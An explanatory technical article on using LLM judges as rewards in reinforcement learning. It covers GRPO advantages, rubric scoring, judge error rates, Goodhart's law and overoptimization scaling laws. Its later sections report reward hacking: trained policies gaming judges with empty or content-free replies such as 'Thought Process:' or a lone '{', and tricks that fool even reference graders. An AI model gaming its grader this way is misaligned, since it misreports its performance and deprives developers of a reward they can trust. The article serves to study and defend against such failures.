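# LLM judges as rewards in reinforcement learning: when their verdicts are unsafe to train on and when a deterministic rule should replace them

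## How does a judge's verdict become a reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring what it did and making the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models apply it late in training, once a model can write fluent text and follow instructions, to make it better at solving mathematics problems, repairing software or doing office tasks with digital tools. A program can score the answer to a sum by comparing it with an answer key. For work that has no answer key, such as a medical explanation or a tactful email, developers often have another language model do the grading.

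The *policy* is the model being trained. A *rollout* is one complete attempt by the policy at a task, including any tool calls, and the *reward* is the number assigned to that attempt. An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted or trained to grade another model's output, and the judge's own output is its *verdict*. Training changes the policy's parameters, the billions of numbers inside its network, but normally not the judge's.

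### One task, from request to reward

Suppose a user types "cancel my Tuesday meeting" to an agent, a language model that can call software tools. NVIDIA's *About Workplace Assistant* describes a training environment where this request would fit, a simulated office with databases for email, calendar, analytics, projects and customer records. The agent has 27 tools and can take at most six tool-calling steps per task.

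The environment sets up a private copy of the office so parallel attempts cannot interfere with each other. The policy receives the request, the list of tools and a message giving today's date, so it can work out which Tuesday the user means. It writes a call to search the calendar, and the environment runs the call and returns the matching events. The policy writes a second call to delete one of them, gets a confirmation, and ends with a short message to the user. If a call fails, the environment returns the error text, and the policy can try again.

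NVIDIA's *Resources Server Implementation* describes a grading step that uses no judge. Code replays the policy's tool calls in one fresh office and a set of known correct calls in another, compares the five databases, and gives a reward of 1 if they all match and 0 if they don't. Any sequence of calls that reaches the right final state earns the 1. Because the email database is one of the five, an agent that deleted the right meeting but also emailed the attendees without being asked would get 0. But the code ignores the agent's closing message, so an agent that cancelled the right meeting and told the user it had cancelled a different one would still get 1.

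In the setup that NVIDIA's *LLM-as-Judge* describes, the environment inserts the request and the policy's response into a prompt template and sends the result to a second model, the judge. The prompt instructs it to end with one of two fixed labels. The example task trains a model not to refuse harmless requests, so the labels are "complied" and "refused". Code searches the judge's text for the labels and uses whichever appears first. The reward is 1.0 for "complied", 0.0 for "refused", and 0.5 if neither label appears.

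### Scoring against a rubric

One label for a whole rollout throws away a lot of information. Many developers instead write a *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria for one task, and ask the judge whether the rollout meets each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give positive weights to properties that a response should have and negative weights to properties it should not, and combine the verdicts as follows:

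reward = (weight of desired criteria met + weight of undesired criteria avoided) ÷ total weight

Weights count by absolute size here, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1.

A rubric for the meeting request might give 5 points for removing the right event, 2 for telling the user which event it was, and −3 for emailing the attendees when nobody asked. The last item penalises an over-action, which is anything beyond what the user asked for or authorised. Ignoring signs, the weights total 10. An agent that cancels the meeting, names it and doesn't email the attendees earns (5 + 2 + 3) ÷ 10 = 1.0. If it also emails them, it earns 0.7. Rewriting the last item as "did not email the attendees", with a weight of +3, gives the same scores.

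### From rewards to new parameters

A reward of 0.7 means little by itself, since on an easy task it might be the worst attempt of the day. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a method that deals with this by comparison, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek was still using it in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The policy attempts the same task several times, and each rollout gets an *advantage*:

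advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

PPO, an older method, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need the second network. For four made-up attempts at the meeting task, the mean reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.255.

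| Rollout | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cancels the meeting and names it | 1.0 | +0.3 | +1.18 |
| B: does the same, and emails the attendees | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| C: cancels the meeting, doesn't name it | 0.8 | +0.1 | +0.39 |
| D: finds no meeting and gives up | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.57 |

Every token (a word or piece of a word) that the policy wrote in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. The update adjusts the parameters to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. It doesn't identify which of A's words or tool calls earned the score, so all of them become more likely. Two mechanisms keep the change small. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from moving a token's probability, and a penalty (the KL term) grows as the policy drifts from a frozen reference copy. The updated policy then produces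 new rollouts, and the cycle repeats. Group sizes vary. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question, while *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) used 16 in its agent training.

In rollout B, the agent emailed people uninvited and lost 3 points for it, but its reward still equaled the group mean. The update therefore doesn't directly make B's behavior less likely. It does so only indirectly, by making A and C more likely.

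Subtracting the mean also removes some of the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly adds the same amount *b* to all four rewards, the mean also rises by *b*, so each reward's difference from the mean is unchanged. The spread doesn't change either, so the advantages are identical. For the same reason, it doesn't matter that rollout D receives 0.3 merely for not sending an email. Mehta and colleagues use a formula that subtracts points when a penalty criterion is violated and adds nothing when it is respected. With matching weights, the two schemes' rewards differ only by a constant within any one group, so GRPO computes the same advantages from both.

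A mistake about a single rollout does not cancel. If the judge overlooks B's email, B's reward rises to 1.0 and its advantage goes from 0 to +0.79, so the update makes uninvited emails more likely.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the grader's scores, however many of the rollouts were wrong (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, 2026). The KL term still acts on such a group, so the parameters may move a little. A penalty that every rollout incurs also has no effect on the advantages. If all four agents had emailed the attendees, each would have lost 0.3, but the mean would have fallen by the same amount. Ties are common in practice. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) sampled 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems from a small Qwen model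 and scored them right or wrong by rule. All eight rewards were the same in about 65% of the groups. A long rubric makes exact ties rarer, since a response that satisfies 28 of 30 criteria scores above one that satisfies 15, while a pass-or-fail check would fail both.

Developers also vary the formula. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Errors that shift every score in a group equally still cancel, and groups with tied scores still provide no training signal, because both effects come from the subtraction.

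### Four places a reward can come from

GRPO can use any number as its reward. Developers get that number in four main ways, which differ in how much information the grader has.

A *learned reward model* is trained on people's comparisons of pairs of responses to the same prompt. It assigns each response a score *r*, fitted so that the probability of someone preferring response *i* to response *j* is e^(r_i) ÷ (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as the standard construction. The conventional version outputs only the score. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) contrasts it with newer generative reward models, which write a critique first and derive the score from that, so they are also LLM judges.

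An *LLM judge without a reference answer* receives the task, the rollout and usually a rubric. In *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026), for example, the policy makes eight attempts at each prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini judges every rubric criterion, and the reward is the share of rubric points earned.

A *judge shown a reference answer* can compare the response with it instead of relying on its own knowledge. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) includes a simple version in which Qwen3-14B reads the prompt, the policy's response and the reference, then gives a score from 1 to 10 that the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. In a second arm, the same model turns each reference into a rubric before training, and the judge then sees the rubric but not the reference, so the distinction between judging with and without a reference isn't always clear.

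A *deterministic rule* is a check that code runs without a model's judgment, giving the same result every time for the same logged actions or final state. The database comparison in NVIDIA's office is one example. *Tulu 3* (2024) coined the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) for training on such checks, where a function gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. The term is now used more loosely, and Mehta and colleagues apply it to rubric criteria that GPT-5-mini judges.

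Real systems combine rules with LLM judges. *DeepSeek-V3.2* used rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks, and a generative reward model with a separate rubric for each prompt for general tasks. A single check can also combine the two. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) built a simulated smartphone in which code compares every state-changing action with a human-annotated solution. The code requires an exact match for values such as ID numbers and calls an LLM judge only for free text, such as the wording of a message.

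NVIDIA recommends a rule over a judge wherever an exact match, a test suite or a known series of tool calls can check the output, because rules are faster, cheaper and more stable. The argument for judges is that much of what people want from a model can't be checked that way. Mahmoud and colleagues give the example of medical and scientific questions, where an answer has to be correct, complete, relevant and safe. Reducing these requirements to code can produce a check that measures very little. Mehta and colleagues make this complaint about IFEval, a well-known benchmark of 25 constraint types that a program can verify, such as word counts and forbidden characters. They say a model can write nonsense and still pass if it avoids commas and the letter "c".

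### Measuring a judge's errors

For a single criterion, a *false positive* is a verdict of "met" when the rollout did not meet it, and a *false negative* is a verdict of "not met" when the rollout did. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, defines the false positive rate as the share of bad responses that the checker accepts, and the false negative rate as the share of good responses that it rejects.

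Papers don't always report false positives as a share of the criteria that responses truly failed. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with the majority vote of three frontier models. For GPT-4o-mini on medical rubrics, they report 82.9% agreement, 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. These add up to 100%, so they are shares of all verdicts. If the responses had truly failed half of the criteria, the false positive rate among those failed criteria would be about 21%, twice the reported figure.

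A check that looks for violations is easier to describe by its *detection rate* (d), the share of real violations it flags, and its *false alarm rate* (q), the share of clean rollouts it wrongly flags. These are easy to confuse with false positive and false negative rates. On a criterion such as "did not email the attendees", a missed violation is a false positive, because the judge marks the criterion as met when the attendees were emailed. The criterion's false positive rate is therefore 1 − d, and its false negative rate is q.

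If a judge's errors are random and don't depend on what the response looks like, the expected reward is the false positive rate for a bad response and 1 minus the false negative rate for a good one. The gap between them is 1 minus both error rates, or d − q for a violation check, and only this gap remains after GRPO subtracts the mean. A check with d = 0.8 and q = 0.1 keeps 70% of the gap that an error-free check would give. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives from this that learning moves in the right direction whenever the gap is above zero, and that noise mainly slows it down. The result depends entirely on the errors being random, which is a strong assumption for a judge whose mistakes may depend on how a response is worded.

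### What the verdict is for

A judge's verdict can serve three purposes, and an error has a different effect in each. If a developer only reports a score, a wrong verdict makes the published number slightly wrong. If the developer uses verdicts to pick the best of several outputs, a wrong verdict lets a bad output through but doesn't change the model. In training, a wrong verdict changes the model's parameters and therefore its later outputs. Developers do move graders from one purpose to another. Mehta and colleagues used the same process to write rubrics for a public benchmark of 75 prompts and for a separate set of 1,000 training prompts.

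Training can also lead to *reward hacking*, where the policy raises its reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. For example, an agent would be hacking its reward if it learned to end with "I contacted nobody else" because the judge then stopped looking for the email. Since the reward rises whether or not the policy has really improved, researchers track both a *training score*, from the grader that sets the reward, and a *reference score*, from a stronger or independent grader that the policy never trains on. Mahmoud and colleagues use one judge to set the reward and a panel of three frontier models for the reference score. Both apply the same rubric to the same responses, so any gap between the scores comes from the judges. A flaw in the rubric itself would not create a gap, so the team had to look for such flaws by asking judges which response was better without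 showing them the rubric.

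## Why can an accurate grader be a bad reward?

Developers usually check a judge by having people or stronger models grade a sample of outputs and counting how often the judge agrees. This agreement rate is an average over the sampled outputs. Training then makes the kinds of output the judge scores highly more common, including those it scores highly by mistake. An error on one output in a thousand barely lowers the agreement rate, yet after training it can affect most of what the policy writes.

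### How one output in a thousand becomes five in six

The KL term makes this effect easy to calculate. It charges the policy for its KL divergence from the starting model (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), and a constant β sets the price. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, state the policy that maximises reward minus this charge, though they write β for the inverse of the β here:

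new probability of an output ∝ starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose an accepted output gets a reward of 1, a rejected one gets 0, and β is about 0.109, which makes exp(1/β) equal to 10,000. The probability of each accepted output relative to each rejected one then rises by a factor of 10,000.

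Suppose the starting model solves a hard mathematics problem honestly 0.01% of the time. Another 0.1% of the time, it writes a wrong answer along with a trick, perhaps a particular closing line, that the judge always accepts. The judge gets everything else right, so 99.9% of its verdicts are correct. Its verdicts imply a success rate of 0.11% when the true rate is 0.01%, which overstates success by 0.1 percentage points.

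Honest solutions get a weight of 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1, tricks get 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, and ordinary failures stay at 0.9989. Dividing each weight by the total, about 12, gives the trained policy's probabilities. The table also shows an easy problem, which the starting model solves honestly 60% of the time and where the trick starts out as common as on the first problem.

| | Hard, before | Hard, after | Easy, before | Easy, after |
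|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 0.01% | 8.3% | 60% | 99.8% |
| Trick | 0.1% | 83.3% | 0.1% | 0.17% |
| Ordinary failure | 99.89% | 8.3% | 39.9% | under 0.01% |
| Success the judge reports | 0.11% | 91.7% | 60.1% | 99.99% |

On the hard problem, the success rate is now 92% according to the judge, but the true rate is 8%. The judge is unchanged and still makes only one kind of mistake, which doesn't stop it from being an excellent reward on the easy problem.

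The outcomes differ because the two problems start with different ratios of tricks to honest solutions. Both earn the same reward, so training multiplies both by the same factor of 10,000 and leaves their ratio unchanged. On the hard problem, tricks were ten times as common as honest solutions before training, and they still are afterward. On the easy problem, honest solutions were 600 times as common as tricks. The share of *accepted* outputs that deserved acceptance is therefore the number to check before training, and on the hard problem it was only 9%. The judge's 99.9% accuracy doesn't reflect this, because nearly all of it comes from correctly rejecting ordinary failures.

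A stronger KL penalty doesn't help much either, because it reduces cheating and honest success by the same factor. If exp(1/β) is 100 instead of 10,000, 9% of outputs use the trick and 0.9% succeed honestly.

The formula treats each problem separately, but a real policy uses one set of parameters for all of them, which makes things worse. With eight rollouts per problem under GRPO, about 8 groups in 1,000 on problems like the hard one would contain a trick, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 would contain an honest solution. If the judge accepts only one rollout in a group, that rollout gets an advantage of about 2.6, compared with roughly 0.8 for a success on the easy problem, so these rare acceptances change the parameters a lot. What the policy learns from an honest solution may help only on similar problems, whereas a line that fools the judge works on any question. Training on hard problems can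 therefore make the trick more common on easy ones too, and the reward there won't reduce it, since the judge scores tricks and honest answers equally.

### Which kinds of Goodhart's law apply

The general principle is Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that people often group under that name, and all four can affect an LLM judge.

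*Regressional* Goodhart needs only an imperfect measure. If a judge's score is the true quality plus some error, then choosing the highest scores also chooses large errors. The worked example is close to this kind. True success on the hard problem did rise, from 0.01% to 8.3%, but the judge's figure rose about eleven times as much. When quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, each extra point of score brings this much true quality on average:

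variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the variance of the error is a quarter of the variance of the quality, each extra point of score means 0.8 extra points of quality on average. This is fairly harmless, because a higher score still means higher quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since someone who knows the ratio can correct for it.

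A more dangerous form, *extremal* Goodhart, occurs when optimisation moves the outputs into a region where nobody has checked the relationship between score and quality. Longer answers might be better throughout the range that a judge's developers tested, but worse at five times the longest length tested. *Embedded Agency* points out that this failure often comes with little or no warning, because the behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range.

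In the *causal* kind, the optimiser changes something that correlated with quality but didn't cause it. The closing line "I contacted nobody else" would be an example if agents that leave people alone tended to write it, since training can add the line without changing what the agent does. Manheim and Garrabrant call the purest version metric manipulation, where someone sets the measurement directly and changes nothing else.

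*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, colonial authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and locals bred cobras to collect the money. Whether a policy in training belongs in this category depends on how far it works out what the judge rewards and plans around it. The distinction makes little difference to the arithmetic, because a trick the policy finds by chance gets the same reward as one it planned.

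The harm from optimising a judge's scores also depends on how its errors are distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which increasing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the gap between measure and goal determines which law holds, and that long tails favour harm. A judge with small errors spread over all its verdicts is therefore a much safer reward than one with the same average error but a few enormous mistakes.

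### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using an earlier generation of graders, learned reward models built on GPT-3. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

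They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, with no change to the policy's parameters. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and *a* and *b* as fitted constants, the curves were:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

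reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain falls more gradually after its peak, reaching zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results at 60,000.

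The small reward model's score kept rising, roughly linearly with *d*, while the gold score began to fall. Someone watching only the training score would have seen steady progress.

Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Making the policy larger changed little. A 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at nearly the same distance as a 1.2-billion-parameter one, with nearly the same gap between the two scores. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, since the gold score at a given distance was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, but it agrees with the arithmetic above, where a stiffer penalty made the trick rarer without improving its ratio to honest work.

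They attribute the part of the shortfall that shows up in *a* to regressional Goodhart, and the downturn mostly to extremal Goodhart. They did not expect to see the adversarial kind, because they thought their models were too weak for it, and they cautioned that their curves might break down once models became capable enough. Today's policies are far more capable than GPT-3, so the exact formulas are a poor guide to a modern training run. The general shape, a rise followed by a fall, has held up better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement learning curve to methods that train directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the stand-in for truth. A simple parabola in *d* fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better supported than the logarithm.

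Aouad and colleagues returned to the question with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Their answer is that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√ min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Going beyond K ≈ log M buys nothing and risks the downturn. The logarithm makes extra data a weak remedy. If the rule held exactly, doubling the gain would mean raising M to the fourth power, from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The fit was very good (R² of 0.97 to 0.99 with noiseless labels, over 600 to 300,000 comparisons), but they tested it on best-of-n and on an idealised version of the KL-penalised policy, and did no reinforcement learning. A prompted LLM judge also has no obvious M, so the law doesn't transfer to it directly.

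### What a good benchmark score can hide

Even before training changes anything, a judge that agrees well with a reference across a whole dataset can be a poor reward for GRPO. GRPO compares rollouts of the same task, so it needs a judge that can tell those rollouts apart. The dataset-wide agreement can come mostly from differences between prompts, because some prompts get better answers than others.

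Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four candidate responses from 0 to 100 for each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across all responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Picking the response GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt captured 21% of the improvement that perfect picking would have achieved over random picking, and found the best response 32% of the time.

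Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference labels. GRPO removes this between-prompt variance when it subtracts the group mean. The judge also used only about 20 distinct scores and gave two responses to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time.

Landesberg then ran five judges on 500 shared prompts. "Gain captured" is the share of the possible improvement over random picking.

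| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within a prompt | Gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Better judges do better on every column, and current models would probably beat all five. But the overall correlation makes each judge look better than it is, and the choice of test set can inflate it further. When Landesberg added one deliberately bad response per prompt to the main benchmark, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, even though it got no better at separating the similar responses.

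Asking the judge to compare two responses directly recovered much of the lost information. On 7,000 matched pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4% and the gain captured rose from 21% to 61%. The advantage disappeared in a stricter best-of-four test that accounted for the extra judge calls. These results come from a fixed judge choosing among fixed responses. Most of the candidates also came from different models or prompts, whereas a GRPO group comes from a single policy. A pilot that sampled from one model captured just 2.2% of the possible gain despite an overall correlation of 0.70, but it had only 24 prompts, too few for a reliable estimate.

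A judge can also give nearly every output the top score, which leaves little difference for training to reward. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write plans that a second, frozen model turned into code. Half of the reward came from running the code, and the other half was a score for the plan's reasoning, multiplied by how much the plan had helped the second model. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored the reasoning from a rubric, it gave the maximum to 573 of 600 logged plans. The trained system then solved 51.5% of problems across four coding benchmarks, slightly below the 52.3% from training on the code results alone. A purpose-built reward model, trained to tell good reasoning from subtly damaged versions of it, reached 54.9%. Both graders followed similar rubrics, so the problem was the prompted judge's failure to distinguish between plans rather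 than the rubric.

### Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested this by changing how a judge gives its verdicts and measuring both the accuracy of the verdicts and the performance of the resulting policies. They used GRPO to train two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical and scientific questions, with eight responses per question. The judge, either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B, set the reward by grading each criterion of a rubric. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained policies on four test sets. To measure the training judges' accuracy, they compared their verdicts with the combined verdicts of three stronger models.

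In the main comparison the judge either marked each criterion true or false, or rated it from 0 to 10. Ratings produced the better policy in 10 of 16 matched comparisons. The split by judge is the interesting part:

| Training judge | Effect of ratings on judgment accuracy | Ratings gave the better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | higher in three of four settings | 3 of 8 comparisons |
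| GPT-OSS-20B | lower in all four settings | 7 of 8 comparisons |

For both judges, the more accurate scoring method was less useful as a reward. Zhang and colleagues suggest that finer scores help because they break ties. Ratings reduced the share of tied response pairs in all eight settings, and the share of groups with identical rewards in seven.

The gains with GPT-OSS-20B were small, averaging about 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, and were often within the variation between repeated runs. The accuracy figures also aren't fully comparable, because a rating earns partial credit for being close to the reference, while a true-or-false verdict is either right or wrong.

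Another of their comparisons shows that ties don't explain everything. When GPT-OSS-20B graded Qwen3-1.7B's medical answers without writing critiques, tied pairs rose from 35% to 69% and groups with identical rewards from 6% to 39%. Losing that additional third of the groups had no visible effect on the resulting policy, which scored 0.262 and 0.323 on the two medical tests, against 0.261 and 0.321 with critiques.

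In the other comparisons, the more accurate grading method was usually also the better reward. Asking for the verdict before the critique gave the best policy in 12 of 16 settings and the most accurate verdicts in five of eight. Grading a whole rubric in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and produced the better policy in only six of 16 comparisons. Accuracy matters, but it is one influence among several and not strong enough for a developer to choose a reward by accuracy alone.

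### When errors only slow learning down

A reward does not have to be nearly perfect. In the model from *Rate or Fate?*, a judge's random errors mainly slow learning down as long as good answers are more likely to pass than bad ones, and the policy still ends up as accurate as it would with a perfect grader. If bad answers are more likely to pass, the policy gets steadily worse. In experiments that injected random errors while training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems, the switch from improvement to decline came where the theory predicted.

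Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured this for Qwen3 8B, also on short Python problems. Code ran three tests on each answer, and the researchers inverted every test result in a randomly chosen fraction of groups. Inverting up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than 1 percentage point on average, and inverting 30% lowered it by about 2 points, from 89% with no inversions. Performance dropped sharply from 40% onwards. The uncertainty is larger than those small losses (at 20%, anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8 is plausible), but a grader that was wrong about a fifth of all groups still trained a good model, which counts in favour of imperfect judges.

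How the errors were distributed also mattered. At a 10% error rate, inverting whole groups gave a best score of 0.891 and inverting individual rollouts gave 0.864, both well above the untrained model's 0.487.

These errors are harmless because they don't repeat. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors every time a problem came up, so no habit of the policy could reliably earn a wrong verdict, and they say that their injected errors don't model a persistent blind spot. An LLM judge's errors do repeat, so a closing line that gets a wrong verdict once will probably get it again.

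In the worked example, the judge at first accepts every honest solution to the hard problem and only 0.1% of the bad outputs, so the gap between its two acceptance rates is 0.999. After training, tricks make up 91% of the remaining bad outputs, so the judge accepts 91% of them and the gap falls to 0.09, even though the judge itself hasn't changed. *Rate or Fate?* notes that the rates may drift during training, and that its equation then gives only the direction of learning at each moment. Developers therefore can't rely on a gap measured before training and have to keep measuring it on new outputs.

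Plesner and colleagues also tried real model graders, which predicted whether the code would pass its tests instead of running it. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, against 0.900 with real tests. They did only one run with each grader, and the graders differed both in how often they were wrong and in what they were wrong about, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the larger drop in score came from repeatable errors.

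## What do models learn when a judge sets their reward?

Models sometimes learn to stop answering. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a run meant to teach Qwen2.5-7B to answer 30,000 questions from a public dataset. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was about ten times the size of the policy. It was given the question, the policy's response and the correct answer, and only had to reply YES or NO to whether the response matched the correct answer.

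During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with only "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these replies correct.

### How many judges accept an empty answer?

To test whether other judges had the same flaw, Zhao and colleagues gave them ten content-free responses to questions from five benchmarks, ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics and general reasoning. The responses included a blank space, a colon, "Thought process:" and the word "Solution" in four languages. None contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive. The last column below gives each judge's agreement with human graders on 500 ordinary responses, measured by Cohen's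 kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Average false positive rate | Worst single case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported |
| General-Verifier (a specialised grader) | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
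| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not reported |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained judge) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts matched people's almost as well as GPT-4o's did, but it accepted an empty answer two times out of three. The agreement test couldn't have revealed this because it used only a model's ordinary attempts to answer.

Large judges can accept a response that is only a colon, even when they are given the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues suspect that these judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the response. When they removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate on grade-school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this can't be the whole explanation.

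Zhao and colleagues tried to fix the flaw by training a judge on examples of it. They had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each ("To solve the problem, we need to find..."), and labelled these sentences as wrong answers. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these and 160,000 ordinary graded responses. The resulting judge, Master-RM-7B, almost never accepted the ten test strings, none of which had appeared in its training data. Most of the improvement over the plain 7B model seems to come from the ordinary examples, since an earlier judge fine-tuned on those alone accepted the strings only 1.1% of the time on average. The 20,000 extra examples mainly reduced the worst-case rate, from 11.5% to 2.9%. Zhao and colleagues report no training run with Master-RM as the reward, so it is unknown whether a policy trained against it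 would find other strings that it wrongly accepts.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested newer judges than those in the table on 471 mathematics problems, using 14 strings of the same sort. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other strings. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted essentially one string, a lone "{". The weakness shown in the table is mostly gone from these two models, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has another in accepting "{". The test covered open models small enough to run alongside training on a single GPU, so it doesn't show how the leading commercial judges would perform.

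### Which flaws does a policy find?

A judge's flaw does no harm until the policy produces a response that exploits it. Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 responses from an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, and only 19 fell into any of their 14 categories of empty or manipulative answers. In control runs from a comparable starting point, nothing went wrong within 300 GRPO steps, even with the most vulnerable of their four main judges.

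So they planted the strings. They fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, with a small share replaced by each type of string, and then ran GRPO against seven judges. For each string they calculated its *exposure*, the number of rewarded copies to expect per training step:

exposure = responses per step × how often the policy writes it × how often the judge accepts it

A string took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first string to take hold was the one with the highest exposure in all 12, but the one the judge accepted most often in only six. All 12 runs used hard problems, where an accepted string received about 2.6 times as much advantage as on easy ones.

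A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. Fine-tuning a small reasoning model for grading raised its accuracy on ordinary answers from 93.3% to 97.9%, but policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three hard-problem runs and the original in only one. Fine-tuning had also raised the judge's acceptance of "{" from 13% to 63%.

These results suggest that the collapse Zhao and colleagues saw was less inevitable than it seems, since it required a policy that already wrote such openers occasionally. Chance also affects whether a run collapses. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs. But experiments with strings planted in a small model are limited evidence about large training runs, where a policy has far more chances to produce something rare.

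### Tricks that also fool the reference grader

An empty answer is easy to notice, but *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that policies learned tricks that also worked on the stronger model meant to catch them.

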